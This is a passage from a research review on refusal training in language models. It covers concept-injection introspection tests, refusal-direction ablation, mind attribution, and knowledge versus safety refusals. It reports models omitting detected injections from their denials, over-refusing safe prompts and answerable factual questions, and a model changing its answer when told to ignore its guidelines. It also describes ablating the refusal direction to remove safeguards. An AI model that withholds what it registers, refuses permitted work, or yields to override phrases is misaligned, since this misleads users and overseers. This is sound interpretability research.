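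These results show that a model's denials can leave out information present in its activations, but not that refusal training causes the omission. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer three explanations but test none of them: post-training may penalise claims of unusual abilities, pre-training text may rarely describe an AI that can examine itself, or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model answers "no" by default. To test the first explanation, researchers could ablate the refusal direction and check whether the signal persists through the last layers.

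The effect of question wording gives some indirect support to the idea of a trained denial. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, with no explanatory text and no mention of injected thoughts, their model distinguished trials with an injected concept from trials without one with 68% accuracy, where chance is 50%. With the technical question, accuracy was 50.1%. The vaguer wording may avoid triggering a denial, but it also makes the question easier, because the model can answer from the concept alone without representing that anything unusual has happened.

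The effect of the explanatory text did not hold across models. In Llama 3.3 70B, it lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

### Training a model to detect steering

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also describes *Steering Awareness* (2026), in which Rivera and Africa fine-tuned models to detect steering. The best detection rate was 95.5% on concepts outside the training set, with no false positives, and the models correctly named up to 71.2% of the concepts. This training also weakened refusal. Since removing refusal improves detection, the two seem to interfere with each other. But further fine-tuning unrelated to introspection can also weaken refusal, so the weakening may not be specific to detection training.

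Reports of injected concepts and refusals must be at least partly separable, because detection can improve with little change in refusal. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector and added it to Gemma's activations in every trial, whether or not they also injected a concept. On 100 new concepts, the vector raised detection by 74.7 points without any false positives. On 500 adversarial prompts, refusals fell only from 10.0% to 9.4%.

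The vector did not improve Gemma's self-knowledge in general. In another test, the researchers wrote some of the model's earlier answers themselves, then asked whether it had written them. With the vector, the share of these answers that it recognised as not its own fell from 36.3% to 16.1%. Its written reasoning also became less likely to mention a hint that had changed its answer. The vector seems to make Gemma more assertive, which helps when it is reluctant to report a detection but not when it should disown an answer.

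Geometric evidence also suggests that detection and refusal are separate. *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026) reports an introspection direction nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction. Macar and colleagues compared the vectors of concepts that Gemma often detected with those of concepts it seldom detected. The direction separating the two groups had a cosine of −0.09 with the refusal direction. A vector that points away from refusal would weaken it, as ablation does, but the small cosine means that this effect alone does not explain why some concepts are easier to detect.

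Wollschläger and colleagues showed that directions at right angles to each other can still interfere in later layers. Refusal could therefore suppress a report of an injected concept even though the two do not share a direction.

### A bias towards "yes"

All these experiments depend on taking a "yes" as evidence that the model detected the injection, but an injection could also just make a model more likely to say "yes". Lindsey tested this with 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Injecting concepts did not increase the number of "yes" answers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found shifts of less than 0.2 points on clear-cut questions. However, they found shifts of up to 25.8 points on questions that often confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids.

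Lederman and Mahowald devised harder controls that closely resemble the original prompt. They asked Qwen3-235B whether a researcher had injected a thought into another model. For injections at many layers, it answered "yes" about as often as when asked about itself. They treat this as a bias towards "yes" specific to this kind of prompt.

With injections at some other layers, the model did claim detections more often for itself than for another model. But at one such setting, in 29% of trials it claimed to feel as though it had hands, and in 16% of its coherent answers it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Its detection rate was higher than either figure, so bias cannot explain all of the detections. A study without such control questions could still considerably overstate the model's ability to detect injections.

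Macar and colleagues found another reason to doubt that a single "yes" direction is responsible. Suppose a model says "yes" whenever an injected vector extends far enough along some direction w. For any two concept vectors A and B,

w · (A − B) = −w · (B − A)

so at most one of the two differences could produce a "yes". In Gemma, both differences produced detections in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts.

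Gemma's false-positive rate of zero comes from trials numbered 1 to 10 in the prompt. When the prompt instead called the trial "Trial 30", the model reliably gave false reports of detecting apples. So the 7.3% false-positive rate measured after ablation may also depend on the prompt.

### Detecting that something is unusual

Lederman and Mahowald accept that models can detect injections but argue that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that a model can detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. In tests of 821 concepts, Qwen3-235B detected up to 53.9% of injections among its coherent answers, depending on the layer, but named at most 13.9% of the concepts correctly. When it named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 74.8% of the time. If the model had partial access to the concept, its wrong answers should have been related to it, such as "mountain" for volcanoes.

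Three further results fit the view that the model first registers an anomaly and then guesses its content, sometimes with help from the steering. When the researchers wrote the concept word into the conversation in advance as the model's own reply, naming improved by up to 17.7 points and detection by up to 11.4. When they stopped the injection before the model began its answer, detection stayed almost the same, but at many layers the model mentioned the concept much less often. Wrong names appeared about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones often came later.

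Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that more information about the concept survives. They injected one of nine concepts, stopped the injection, and had the model choose from a numbered list in shuffled order. To measure how much its choice Y revealed about the injected concept X, they used mutual information:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

The measure is 0 bits if the choice gives no information about the concept and log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits if it always identifies the concept. The late layers reached 1.66 bits with the best prompt. The model identified programming almost every time, but never cats or bread.

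Lederman and Mahowald object that this may show only that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognises them as unusual. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point. They found that prompts that improved detection in their main model also tended to improve identification, which suggests a shared ability, but they found no significant link in the two larger models.

An anomaly detector might not be monitoring the model's internal state. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues report that Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found that models could not reliably distinguish changes to their activations from matched changes to the input text. A model might therefore report an injected thought for the same reason it would react to an odd sentence.

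The results of refusal ablation in Gemma therefore best support the claim that the ordinary model often has evidence of a disturbance but does not report it. There is less evidence that it also has a suppressed ability to name the disturbance, since the steering itself can explain many of the correct names.

None of this shows that a model has subjective experience. Lindsey distinguishes phenomenal consciousness (raw experience) from access consciousness (having information available for reasoning and report). The results arguably bear on access consciousness, but they are not direct evidence about phenomenal consciousness. The other details in a model's report call for the same caution. When the researchers injected the concept of chocolate, Gemma described "an epic poem dedicated to chocolate". They could check that it had named the right concept, but they had no measurement for checking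 the feelings it described.

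## Suppressed attributions of mind

A model trained to deny having feelings may also become less likely to attribute them to anything else. Mind attribution means attributing consciousness, feeling, intention or agency to oneself or another entity, such as a dog, a chatbot or a god. If all such judgements draw on one representation, training a model to reject them about itself could also lead it to attribute less feeling to a cow.

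### Rating the minds of cheetahs, oceans and cars

Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, looked for this effect by ablating the refusal direction in three instruct models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They gave each model, with and without the ablation, a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure how readily people see minds in non-human things. Respondents rate, for instance, to what extent a cheetah experiences emotions, the ocean has consciousness or a car has free will, from 0 ("Not at All") to 10 ("Very Much").

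The researchers added similar questions about chatbots and humans, one about belief in God, and five about the model itself: whether it is conscious, sentient, an agent or a person, and whether it has a soul. Each model reasoned in writing before giving a number and answered every question 100 times. For comparison, 500 US residents had answered the questions about animals, natural objects, technology and chatbots in 2023.

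The table shows how much the average rating rose after ablation. Belief in God is also on a scale from 0 to 10.

| What the models rated | All three models | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbots | 2.28 | 1.82 | 3.41 | 1.61 |
| Technology | 2.13 | 1.56 | 3.55 | 1.26 |
| Natural objects | 2.32 | 1.42 | 4.11 | 1.41 |
| Animals | 1.62 | 0.88 | 2.92 | 1.07 |
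| Humans | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 1.28 |
| The model itself | 2.07 | 1.26 | 3.16 | 1.75 |
| Belief in God | 2.94 | 2.81 | 6.00 | 0.00 |

Ratings of the model itself and of every non-human category rose in all three models. Ratings of humans rose significantly less, and that increase was only borderline significant.

The result for God is much less stable. It comes from a single question, and Gemma-2-9B's answer did not change. When the models answered without reasoning first, the average increase shrank from 2.94 to 0.43, and Gemma-2-2B, which had shown the largest change, showed none. The four possible answers also describe a personal history, such as having always believed in God. A model trained to say it has no beliefs would probably choose "I don't believe in God now, and I never have". If ablation weakens that self-description, the score can rise without any change in how the model represents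 religion.

A similar problem affects the ratings, because the scale has no option to decline. More than 99% of the answers were valid, so a model that would otherwise refuse a question about the ocean's consciousness may have given a low rating instead. A rating of 0 could mean either that the ocean has no mind or that the assistant shouldn't speculate about it.

A higher rating also means more mind on every question, so a general shift towards higher ratings would look the same as a greater tendency to attribute minds. A few questions unrelated to minds whose answers should be low, such as how edible a mountain is, would have tested for this. Ratings for humans rose only slightly, which is some evidence against a general shift, but they were already high and had less room to rise. Kim and colleagues also report no control in which they ablate a random direction.

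### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others know, want or believe. SimpleToM, one of the tests in the study, describes a woman who puts a can of soup in her shopping basket. The can contains a piece of broken glass. To predict that she will pay for it, a model has to separate what she knows from what it has been told about the glass.

Some psychologists regard seeing minds in non-human things as an extension of theory of mind, the ability to understand what other people think and feel. If so, refusal training that suppressed mind attribution might also make a model worse at understanding people. Kim and colleagues found no significant change in theory of mind after ablation, and they conclude that it is separable from attributing minds to non-human things.

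A non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with no effect. They may also be compatible with a sizeable one. The standard errors in the study give an approximate 95% confidence interval for each test:

interval = estimated change ± 1.96 × standard error

| Test | Questions | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MoToMQA, theory-of-mind questions | 70 | +2.4 | −5.0 to +9.7 |
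| HI-ToM | 200 | −4.2 | −9.1 to +0.8 |
| SimpleToM | 400 | +0.8 | −2.4 to +3.9 |

All three intervals include zero, but the interval for the first test also includes a gain of nearly 10 points, and the one for the second includes a loss of 9. To show that an effect is negligible, researchers would have to choose a margin in advance and find that the whole interval fits inside it. None of these three intervals would fit inside a margin of, for example, 3 points either way.

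The average can also hide opposite changes in different models. On the MoToMQA questions, accuracy fell by 8.6 points in Llama and rose by 10.0 in Gemma-2-2B, though neither change was significant by itself.

Still, a large effect on theory of mind looks unlikely. When the models answered HI-ToM without reasoning first, their accuracy rose by 2.0 points, which suggests that the earlier drop of 4.2 points was mostly chance. Ratings of chatbots rose by almost a quarter of the scale, and no theory-of-mind result changed by a comparable amount. The two tasks also require different judgments, since a model can work out what a shopper knows without taking any view on whether oceans are conscious.

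### From 97 to 122 degrees

Kim and colleagues then compared the base and instruct versions of Llama-3-8B. They computed three difference-in-means directions from pairs of written answers:

- safety: refusing a harmful request, minus complying with it
- mind attribution: affirming that something has a mind, minus denying it
- theory of mind: a correct inference about a character, minus an incorrect one

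This safety direction differs from the one they ablated, which came from comparing harmful with harmless requests. The angles therefore do not directly explain the ablation results.

In the last of the model's 32 layers, the angle between the safety and mind-attribution directions was 97° in the base model and 122° in the instruct model. The cosines are

cos 97° ≈ −0.12

cos 122° ≈ −0.53

In the base model, the mind-attribution and safety directions are nearly at right angles, so moving an activation one unit along the mind-attribution direction lowers its safety component by only 0.12. In the instruct model, the same movement lowers it by 0.53. Kim and colleagues interpret this to mean that the instruct model represents mind attribution as unsafe.

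The cosine fell by 0.41 in the last layer, but by only 0.167 on average across all layers. The last layer is the closest to the output, where activations largely reflect the next word. The study describes the angle between safety and theory of mind as largely unchanged in that layer, though it went from 85° to 77°, a cosine change of about +0.14. Across all layers, the average change for theory of mind was only +0.001, so the averages support the contrast better than the last layer does.

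The researchers also tested whether the shift came from the subjects of the questions. They kept the robots and cheetahs but asked about physical or functional properties, such as a robot's durability or a cheetah's speed. The resulting direction did not shift significantly relative to safety (+0.036), so the original shift is unlikely to come simply from contrasting affirmative sentences with negative ones.

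However, the affirmative answers in this control are true, since robots are durable and cheetahs are fast. An instruct model would probably treat "the average robot is conscious" as false. The shift might therefore reflect the difference between true and false claims. A control with false claims about physical properties could test this.

The statistical test treats the 32 layers as independent, but each layer adds to what the earlier ones produced, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value below 0.001 suggests. The comparison also covers all of Llama's post-training, including any examples of how the assistant should describe itself. An angle alone does not show how the model uses a direction. Kim and colleagues left out Gemma because they lacked access to its base versions, but Minder and colleagues compared the base and instruct versions of Gemma 2 2B, so others could repeat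 the measurement there.

### Steering towards claims of consciousness

Refusal training might lower all these ratings through one central change, making a model deny its own consciousness. The same group explored this idea in a July 2026 follow-up, *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026). They computed a consciousness vector from 3,096 prompts with answers that affirm or deny being conscious, then added it to the three instruct models without ablating refusal.

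The answers come from *The Consciousness Cluster* (Chua, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the preferences that emerge in models that claim to be conscious. The follow-up steered finished models rather than training them to make such claims, so its results may differ from those of training.

The table gives average ratings from 0 to 10.

| What was rated | People | Instruct models | Refusal ablated | Steered towards consciousness |
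| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animals | 6.25 | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 |
| Natural objects | 2.36 | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 |
| Technology | 1.86 | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 |
| Humans | – | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 |
| The model itself | – | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 |

Steering raised the same ratings as ablation did, by roughly twice as much. The size of this increase is partly the researchers' choice, because they only considered steering strengths that raised the models' ratings of themselves by 2 to 7 points, and favoured those with a larger effect. The more informative result is that the ratings of animals, oceans and machines rose too.

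Steering also removed most of the differences between these categories. In the ordinary instruct models, average ratings ranged from 1.88 for technology to 7.00 for humans. With steering, they all fell between 6.82 and 7.54, so the models attributed about as much mind to natural objects as to humans. This looks more like a general tendency to affirm minds than a return to human beliefs. Both interventions brought only the animal ratings closer to people's averages. For chatbots, natural objects and technology, the ordinary models were already within 0.2 points of those averages, and both interventions moved their ratings further away.

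Average ratings for 13 supernatural items, including ghosts, telepathy and werewolves, also rose, from 1.20 to 1.63 with ablation and to 2.11 with steering, on a scale where 2 means that something probably exists. Theory-of-mind scores again changed little after ablation (−1.4 points on MoToMQA and +0.2 on HI-ToM). Kim and colleagues report that the models they examined at the start of the project got worse at theory of mind when claims of consciousness were suppressed, but they give no figures.

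### Does self-denial come first?

Refusal training could produce these results in two ways. It could make a model deny its own consciousness, and this denial could then lower its ratings of other things. Or it could strengthen a general habit of denial that lowers all the ratings separately.

The steering experiment seems to favour the first order, because the researchers changed how the model represents its own consciousness and the other ratings followed. But in Llama the consciousness vector v has a cosine of about 0.26 with the mind-attribution direction m. If both have length 1, adding v with strength c changes an activation x along m as well:

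m · (x + c v) = m · x + 0.26 c

Steering therefore also directly raises the ratings of animals and oceans. A vector that separates affirmations from denials may also encode a general tendency to affirm.

A better test would ablate the refusal direction while keeping the consciousness component at its ordinary value. Let x be the activation in an ordinary run and x′ the activation with refusal ablated. The correction is

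x″ = x′ + (v · x − v · x′) v

If the ratings of animals still rose, the increase could not depend entirely on the model's view of its own consciousness. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether self-attribution mediates the effect.

The results for Gemma-2-9B are some evidence against the first order. In the follow-up, ablation raised this model's rating of its own consciousness only from 0.00 to 0.15, but raised its rating of animals from 2.92 to 4.12. However, ablation also raised its rating of itself as an agent from 0.05 to 3.37, so another kind of self-attribution could still be involved.

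### Where the denials come from

Kim and colleagues call the suppression of mind attribution an unintended consequence of training against malicious use. They base this on the 260 harmful requests they used to find the refusal direction. A language model judged that 97.7% of these did not attribute any human qualities to an AI. But the researchers chose these requests, which are not a sample of what Meta and Google used to train the models. If the developers also trained their models to deny being conscious, ablating refusal could remove those denials too, just as it could remove denials of injected concepts.

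*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) examines a family of models whose training data is public. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, a large pre-training collection, and occurs about 0.28 times per billion tokens in a collection that approximates OLMo 2's pre-training data. It occurs roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times per billion tokens in OLMo 2's supervised fine-tuning dialogues. The phrase can introduce many kinds of answer, but the difference is so large that the model must have learned this way of speaking mostly from examples that developers selected.

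When asked whether it was conscious, the finished version of OLMo 2 1B answered no 23 times out of 25, but changing the prompt easily changed its answer. When Šekrst asked for a single word with no hedging, it answered no 15 times and yes 9 times. When told to ignore its guidelines, it answered yes 19 times. These answers don't seem to depend on a stable representation of the model's own state, though much larger models may behave differently.

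The strength of the denial also varies between developers. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) analysed 4,595 conversations with 115 models from more than 25 providers. In each conversation, the model was asked to choose a creative writing prompt for its own enjoyment, write the piece, and answer a survey about what the process had been like. When asked to choose a prompt, the model denied having preferences in 11.4% of conversations. In the survey, it denied having experiences in 18.0%.

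For 84 of the 115 models, the denial rate was at most 25% at both steps. Models in the Qwen 3.5 family denied in 82–95% of conversations at both steps, while Meta's Llama models almost never did. GPT-5.1's denial rate rose from 5% at the first step to 85% in the survey, so the form of the question also affects how often models deny.

DeTure attributes these differences to the developers' training policies. This is plausible, but the study includes no training experiment, and language models assigned the labels. DeTure also found that models that denied having preferences still wrote about thresholds, archives and erasure, and calls this consciousness "with the serial numbers filed off". But those are common subjects in literary fiction, so they are poor evidence of a suppressed self-description.

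Kim and colleagues found similar variation in their experiments. All three models refused at least 92% of requests in a test of harmful behaviour, but in the follow-up, the ordinary instruct models' ratings of their own consciousness were 5.34 for Llama, 1.88 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.00 for Gemma-2-9B. Learning to refuse harmful requests therefore does not by itself produce a firm denial of consciousness.

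Researchers could separate the two sources by training one model only to refuse harmful requests and another to also reject being treated as a person. If only the second model gave animals low ratings for mind, the side effect would come from how developers teach the assistant to describe itself.

### Whether a denial hides a different answer

The word "suppressed" implies that the model still represents the answer it no longer gives. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) looked for such an answer in Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters. They trained a linear classifier to predict from the activations whether the true answer to a question is yes or no.

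To keep such a classifier from simply predicting what the model will say, Kaiser and Enderby included cases where the model's answer differs from the true one. In some, they told the model always to answer yes or always to answer no. In others, they asked whether it knew things that post-training would lead it to deny knowing, such as how people commit certain crimes. On new questions of the second kind, Qwen3-32B answered no while the classifier indicated that the true answer was yes.

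On roughly 50 questions about sentience, the classifier mostly agreed with the denials. For questions about humans, Qwen3-32B gave "yes" an average probability of 0.97, and the classifier gave 0.98. For questions about the model itself, the figures were 0.12 and 0.07. The result hardly changed when the researchers trained the classifier on general facts about cities and animals instead. Two other kinds of classifier were less consistent, but they also tended to follow whatever answer the model had been told to give.

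If this is right, ablating refusal would change what these models represent as true about themselves, rather than let them say what they already represented. Kaiser and Enderby suggest this explanation for the results of a 2025 study by Berg and colleagues, in which suppressing features related to deception and role-play made Llama 3.3 70B more likely to claim consciousness. Running the same classifier before and after refusal ablation would directly test whether the representation changes. Kaiser and Enderby did not ask about animal minds, so the classifier results leave open whether models suppress attributions of mind to animals.

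Training can also change such a representation, with effects elsewhere. *The Consciousness Cluster* examines these effects for claims of consciousness, and *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) gives related evidence on other beliefs. In the second study, researchers trained each model in only one role, an ordinary person speaking to a counsellor. The trained belief carried over to other roles at 44–88% of its original strength.

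Models trained to believe they were worthless were also less likely to state a need of their own than models trained to believe the opposite. The difference was 12.5 to 15.3 points in four sets of results, compared with 3.9 to 7.9 points for two other pairs of beliefs. A narrow change in how a model describes itself can therefore affect its behaviour in other situations. Similarly, preference training against denial improved the detection of injected concepts.

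### Correction or distortion

On one reading, post-training corrects claims that had no basis. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, point out that a language model can produce "I am in pain" only because people have written such sentences. They also warn that human feedback can reward or penalise claims of experience regardless of whether they are true. A model that stops claiming to be conscious, or rates a television set's emotions at 0, may just have stopped imitating text that people wrote about something else.

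This argument supports removing confident claims, but not replacing them with confident denials. Šekrst argues that a trained denial is no better evidence than a trained affirmation, because neither depends on the state it describes. Kaiser and Enderby note that OpenAI, in its published guidelines, asks its assistant to treat the question as unsettled. The GPT-OSS models nevertheless deny sentience quite firmly, though it is unclear whether the guidelines apply to them.

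On the other reading, the training also distorts judgements it was not meant to affect. The ratings of animal minds best support this reading. The instruct models rated them at 4.04 on average, well below the 6.25 that people gave, and Kim and colleagues cite scientific work that takes animal consciousness seriously. A model that underrates what animals can feel might give worse advice about how to treat them.

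However, the shortfall comes only from the two Gemma models, which gave average ratings of 3.02 and 2.92. Llama-3-8B's average was 6.23, almost exactly the human average, and ablation raised it to 6.63. Refusal may have lowered Llama's rating a little, but this does not make the ordinary model less accurate or less humanlike than the ablated one.

It is harder to say what would count as a distortion of religious belief. The follow-up compared the models' answers with people's on 95 questions from the General Social Survey, a survey of US adults, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

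D = Σ p(people) log [ p(people) / p(model) ]

The sum is over the possible answers, and a lower D means a closer match. Ablation lowered D by 0.31 and steering lowered it by 0.83. The researchers describe the resulting responses as more human-like.

This measure strongly penalises a model for being confident. If 70% of people answer yes to a question, a model that says yes 99% of the time has a D of 0.78, while one that says yes 50% of the time has a D of only 0.08. Part of the improvement could therefore come from less confident answers. On some questions, however, the steered models did move towards people's opinions. When asked about life after death, on a scale from −1 for no to +1 for yes, people averaged 0.61, the ordinary models averaged −0.73 and the steered models averaged 0.53.

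But more human-like answers are not always better. Some of the survey questions, such as whether the respondent had a bar or bat mitzvah or how often they went to religious services at age 11 or 12, are about experiences no language model has had. A model becomes less accurate on these questions as it answers more like a person.

The survey prompt also told the models that they could decline by choosing the neutral option. On belief in God, the ordinary models averaged 0.03, almost exactly neutral, while people averaged 0.58. An assistant used by people of many faiths may have good reason to stay neutral. Refusal training would be more clearly harmful if it made a model worse at explaining what believers think, or at discussing religion with them, but neither of Kim and colleagues' studies measured that.

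## Effects on knowledge and reasoning

Refusal training can lower a model's scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The model may have lost an ability, or it may decline questions it could answer or reason less before answering. Ablating refusal in instruct models hardly changes their scores on tests of theory of mind or general knowledge, so refusal probably lowers those scores very little. This result doesn't rule out lost abilities, because ablation could not restore an ability that training had destroyed.

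### Declining for lack of knowledge

Assistants decline some questions because they lack the information to answer them. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, outputs an apology saying that it can't find a sports figure of that name. When it continues the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a conversation, it produces an invented answer, pickleball. Researchers traced this difference with a kind of transcoder.

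The apology depends on a group of "can't answer" features. Features that are active in any conversation with an assistant switch them on, so the model declines by default. Features for unfamiliar names further strengthen the "can't answer" features. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball".

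Interventions mostly confirmed this account. Strengthening the known-answer features on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, and weakening them on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". However, strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

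A simple formula shows how the circuit can misfire. Let b be the default, u the contribution of an unfamiliar name and k the inhibition from known people and answers:

can't answer = max(0, b + u − k)

Suppose the model declines when this activity is greater than the strength of the answer it can recall. The numbers below are invented, with b = 3.

| Question about | u | k | Can't answer | Recalled answer | Result |
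| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An unknown person | 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Declines |
| A famous person, known fact | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | Answers correctly |
| A famous person, unknown fact | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Invents an answer |
| An obscure person, known fact | 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 | Declines needlessly |

The researchers found a case like the third row. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, and inhibiting them eventually made it decline. In the fourth row, the model declines to give a fact that it has learned. This case follows from the circuit, although the researchers did not demonstrate it.

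Fine-tuning seems to have built this circuit by repurposing a mechanism from pre-training. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find directions for known and unknown entities in a base model. Steering the chat model along these directions changed whether it declined to answer.

The directions for unknown entities also weakened the attention heads that retrieve facts about an entity. When a model refuses for lack of knowledge, it may therefore never have retrieved the fact. In that case, a probe for the answer would fail even if the weights still stored the fact.

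### Knowledge refusals and safety refusals

Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals on safety grounds often sound alike. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses matched sets of four prompts to test whether they share a mechanism. In one set, all four prompts ask how to find a phone number.

| Reason to decline | Whose number the model should decline to find | Whose number it should help to find |
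| --- | --- | --- |
| Lack of knowledge | A character in a novel | The Library of Congress |
| Safety | A named person in the user's building | The building's management office |

Son and colleagues studied instruct versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Developers seldom publish how they trained each kind of refusal, so the researchers also trained a copy of each model on knowledge refusals and then on safety refusals, using the same procedure for all three. They kept only the 213 sets of prompts for which all six models declined the prompts they were meant to decline and answered the rest, which leaves out borderline cases.

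Son and colleagues found a cosine between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on the model, between the difference-in-means directions for the two kinds of refusal. Joad and colleagues had found a cosine of 0.30 in Gemma between the directions for general safety requests and for requests beyond the model's abilities. Matching the topics probably explains part of this difference, but Son and colleagues also reported the cosine at the layer where it was highest.

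They then split each direction into a common part and a part specific to that kind of refusal. The common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95, where the whole direction has length 1. This sounds like further evidence of a shared mechanism, but it follows from the cosine ρ alone:

length of the common part = √((1 + ρ) / 2)

Even two directions at right angles would each have a common part of 0.71.

Probes transferred better from safety refusals to knowledge refusals than in the other direction. A probe trained to separate refused from answered safety prompts was 80–86% accurate on knowledge prompts, but a probe trained on knowledge prompts was only 58–63% accurate on safety prompts, where chance is 50%. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals depend more on the part that both kinds share. The knowledge probe may instead have learned to detect fictional or nonexistent targets, which would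 not help with safety prompts.

Viewed through the logit lens, the common direction favoured words such as "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". The difference between the two directions separated words such as "illegal" and "privacy" from words such as "presently", and became pronounced only in the last few layers. Son and colleagues therefore describe the model as first committing to refusing and then specifying why.

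Steering supports the idea of a shared component. Adding either direction made the models decline more of the prompts they normally answered, with a strong effect in Llama and a weak one in Gemma. In one example pair, the parts specific to each direction changed the reason the model gave.

The order of the two steps is less certain. The uneven transfer between probes already appears in early layers, so the model distinguishes knowledge refusals from safety refusals in some way long before the last few layers. To test the order, researchers could swap middle-layer activations between the two kinds of refusal and see whether the reason for refusing changes.

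### Whether one kind of refusal training affects the other

A shared component predicts that training one kind of refusal will also strengthen the other. Suppose safety training shifts a model's activations by η along the safety direction, even when the model receives a factual question. The component along the knowledge-refusal direction then rises by

η · cos(knowledge direction, safety direction) ≈ 0.7η to 0.8η

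The model would then probably decline more factual questions, including some it could answer. Training on ordinary questions paired with answers could prevent this by keeping the shift from affecting factual questions.

Son and colleagues trained copies of each model on only one kind of refusal, though not to test this prediction. The table shows how these copies performed on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, and how often they refused safe prompts from XSTest.

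| Model | Further training | TriviaQA correct | TriviaQA wrong | TriviaQA declined | Safe prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 63.1% | 19.8% | 17.2% | 26.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Knowledge refusals | 51.6% | 8.7% | 39.7% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Safety refusals | 48.5% | 19.2% | 32.3% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 45.3% | 30.3% | 24.5% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Knowledge refusals | 43.8% | 11.0% | 45.2% | 54.8% |
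| Qwen2.5-7B | Safety refusals | 39.5% | 20.6% | 40.0% | 20.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 68.2% | 19.6% | 12.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Knowledge refusals | 53.3% | 9.2% | 37.5% | 68.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Safety refusals | 45.5% | 12.6% | 41.9% | 79.6% |

Safety training made all three models decline more factual questions, as predicted. In Llama, the share of correct answers fell by almost as much as the share of refusals rose, and the share of wrong answers hardly changed, so the lost correct answers appear to have become refusals rather than mistakes. In Qwen, the extra refusals mostly replaced wrong answers, which is a benefit.

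Knowledge training made Llama and Qwen refuse more safe prompts, but Gemma refused fewer. Gemma's results are hard to interpret because the original model refused 82.8% of the safe XSTest prompts but only 78.0% of the unsafe ones.

The shared component cannot fully explain the results, because safety training increased refusals of factual questions while reducing refusals of safe XSTest prompts. The safety data were designed to reduce over-refusal, so they may have taught the models to answer harmless prompts that sound dangerous without making them more willing to answer factual questions.

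The order of training also affected how often models refused the safe prompts. They refused 15–32% when they learned safety refusals last and 66–84% when they learned knowledge refusals last.

General abilities changed less consistently. After safety training, MMLU scores fell by 1.5 points in Qwen and 14.5 in Gemma. School mathematics scores fell by 15 points in Llama but rose in the other two models.

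These effects of training are all changes in scores, and Son and colleagues did not measure whether the shared component had become stronger on factual questions. They also did not train a copy of the model on ordinary questions and answers for comparison, so further fine-tuning of any kind could have caused some of the changes.

### The reasoning cost of safety training

Researchers call a loss of general ability from safety training a "safety tax" or "alignment tax". *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax on reasoning as the drop in a model's reasoning performance J:

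tax = J(before safety training) − J(after safety training), if this is positive

The idea that alignment training can weaken a model's other abilities predates reasoning models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes work by Lin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning from human feedback lowered performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering.

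In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how safety training affects reasoning in s1.1-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful requests with safe answers from one of two datasets: DirectRefusal, where every refusal follows the same short piece of reasoning, or SafeChain, where the reasoning is long and varies with the request.

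Training on either dataset lowered the model's accuracy, but DirectRefusal lowered it much more. On a competition test with 30 problems, the number of correct answers fell from 12 to 4 with DirectRefusal and to 9 with SafeChain. DirectRefusal also reduced the share of harmful answers to harmful requests from 60.4% to 0.8%, while SafeChain reduced it to 30.8%.

Training another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, on SafeChain lowered its score on a science test by only one percentage point, or two questions out of 198. A related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers, so Huang and colleagues suggested that safety training does less damage when the training text resembles what the model would write itself.

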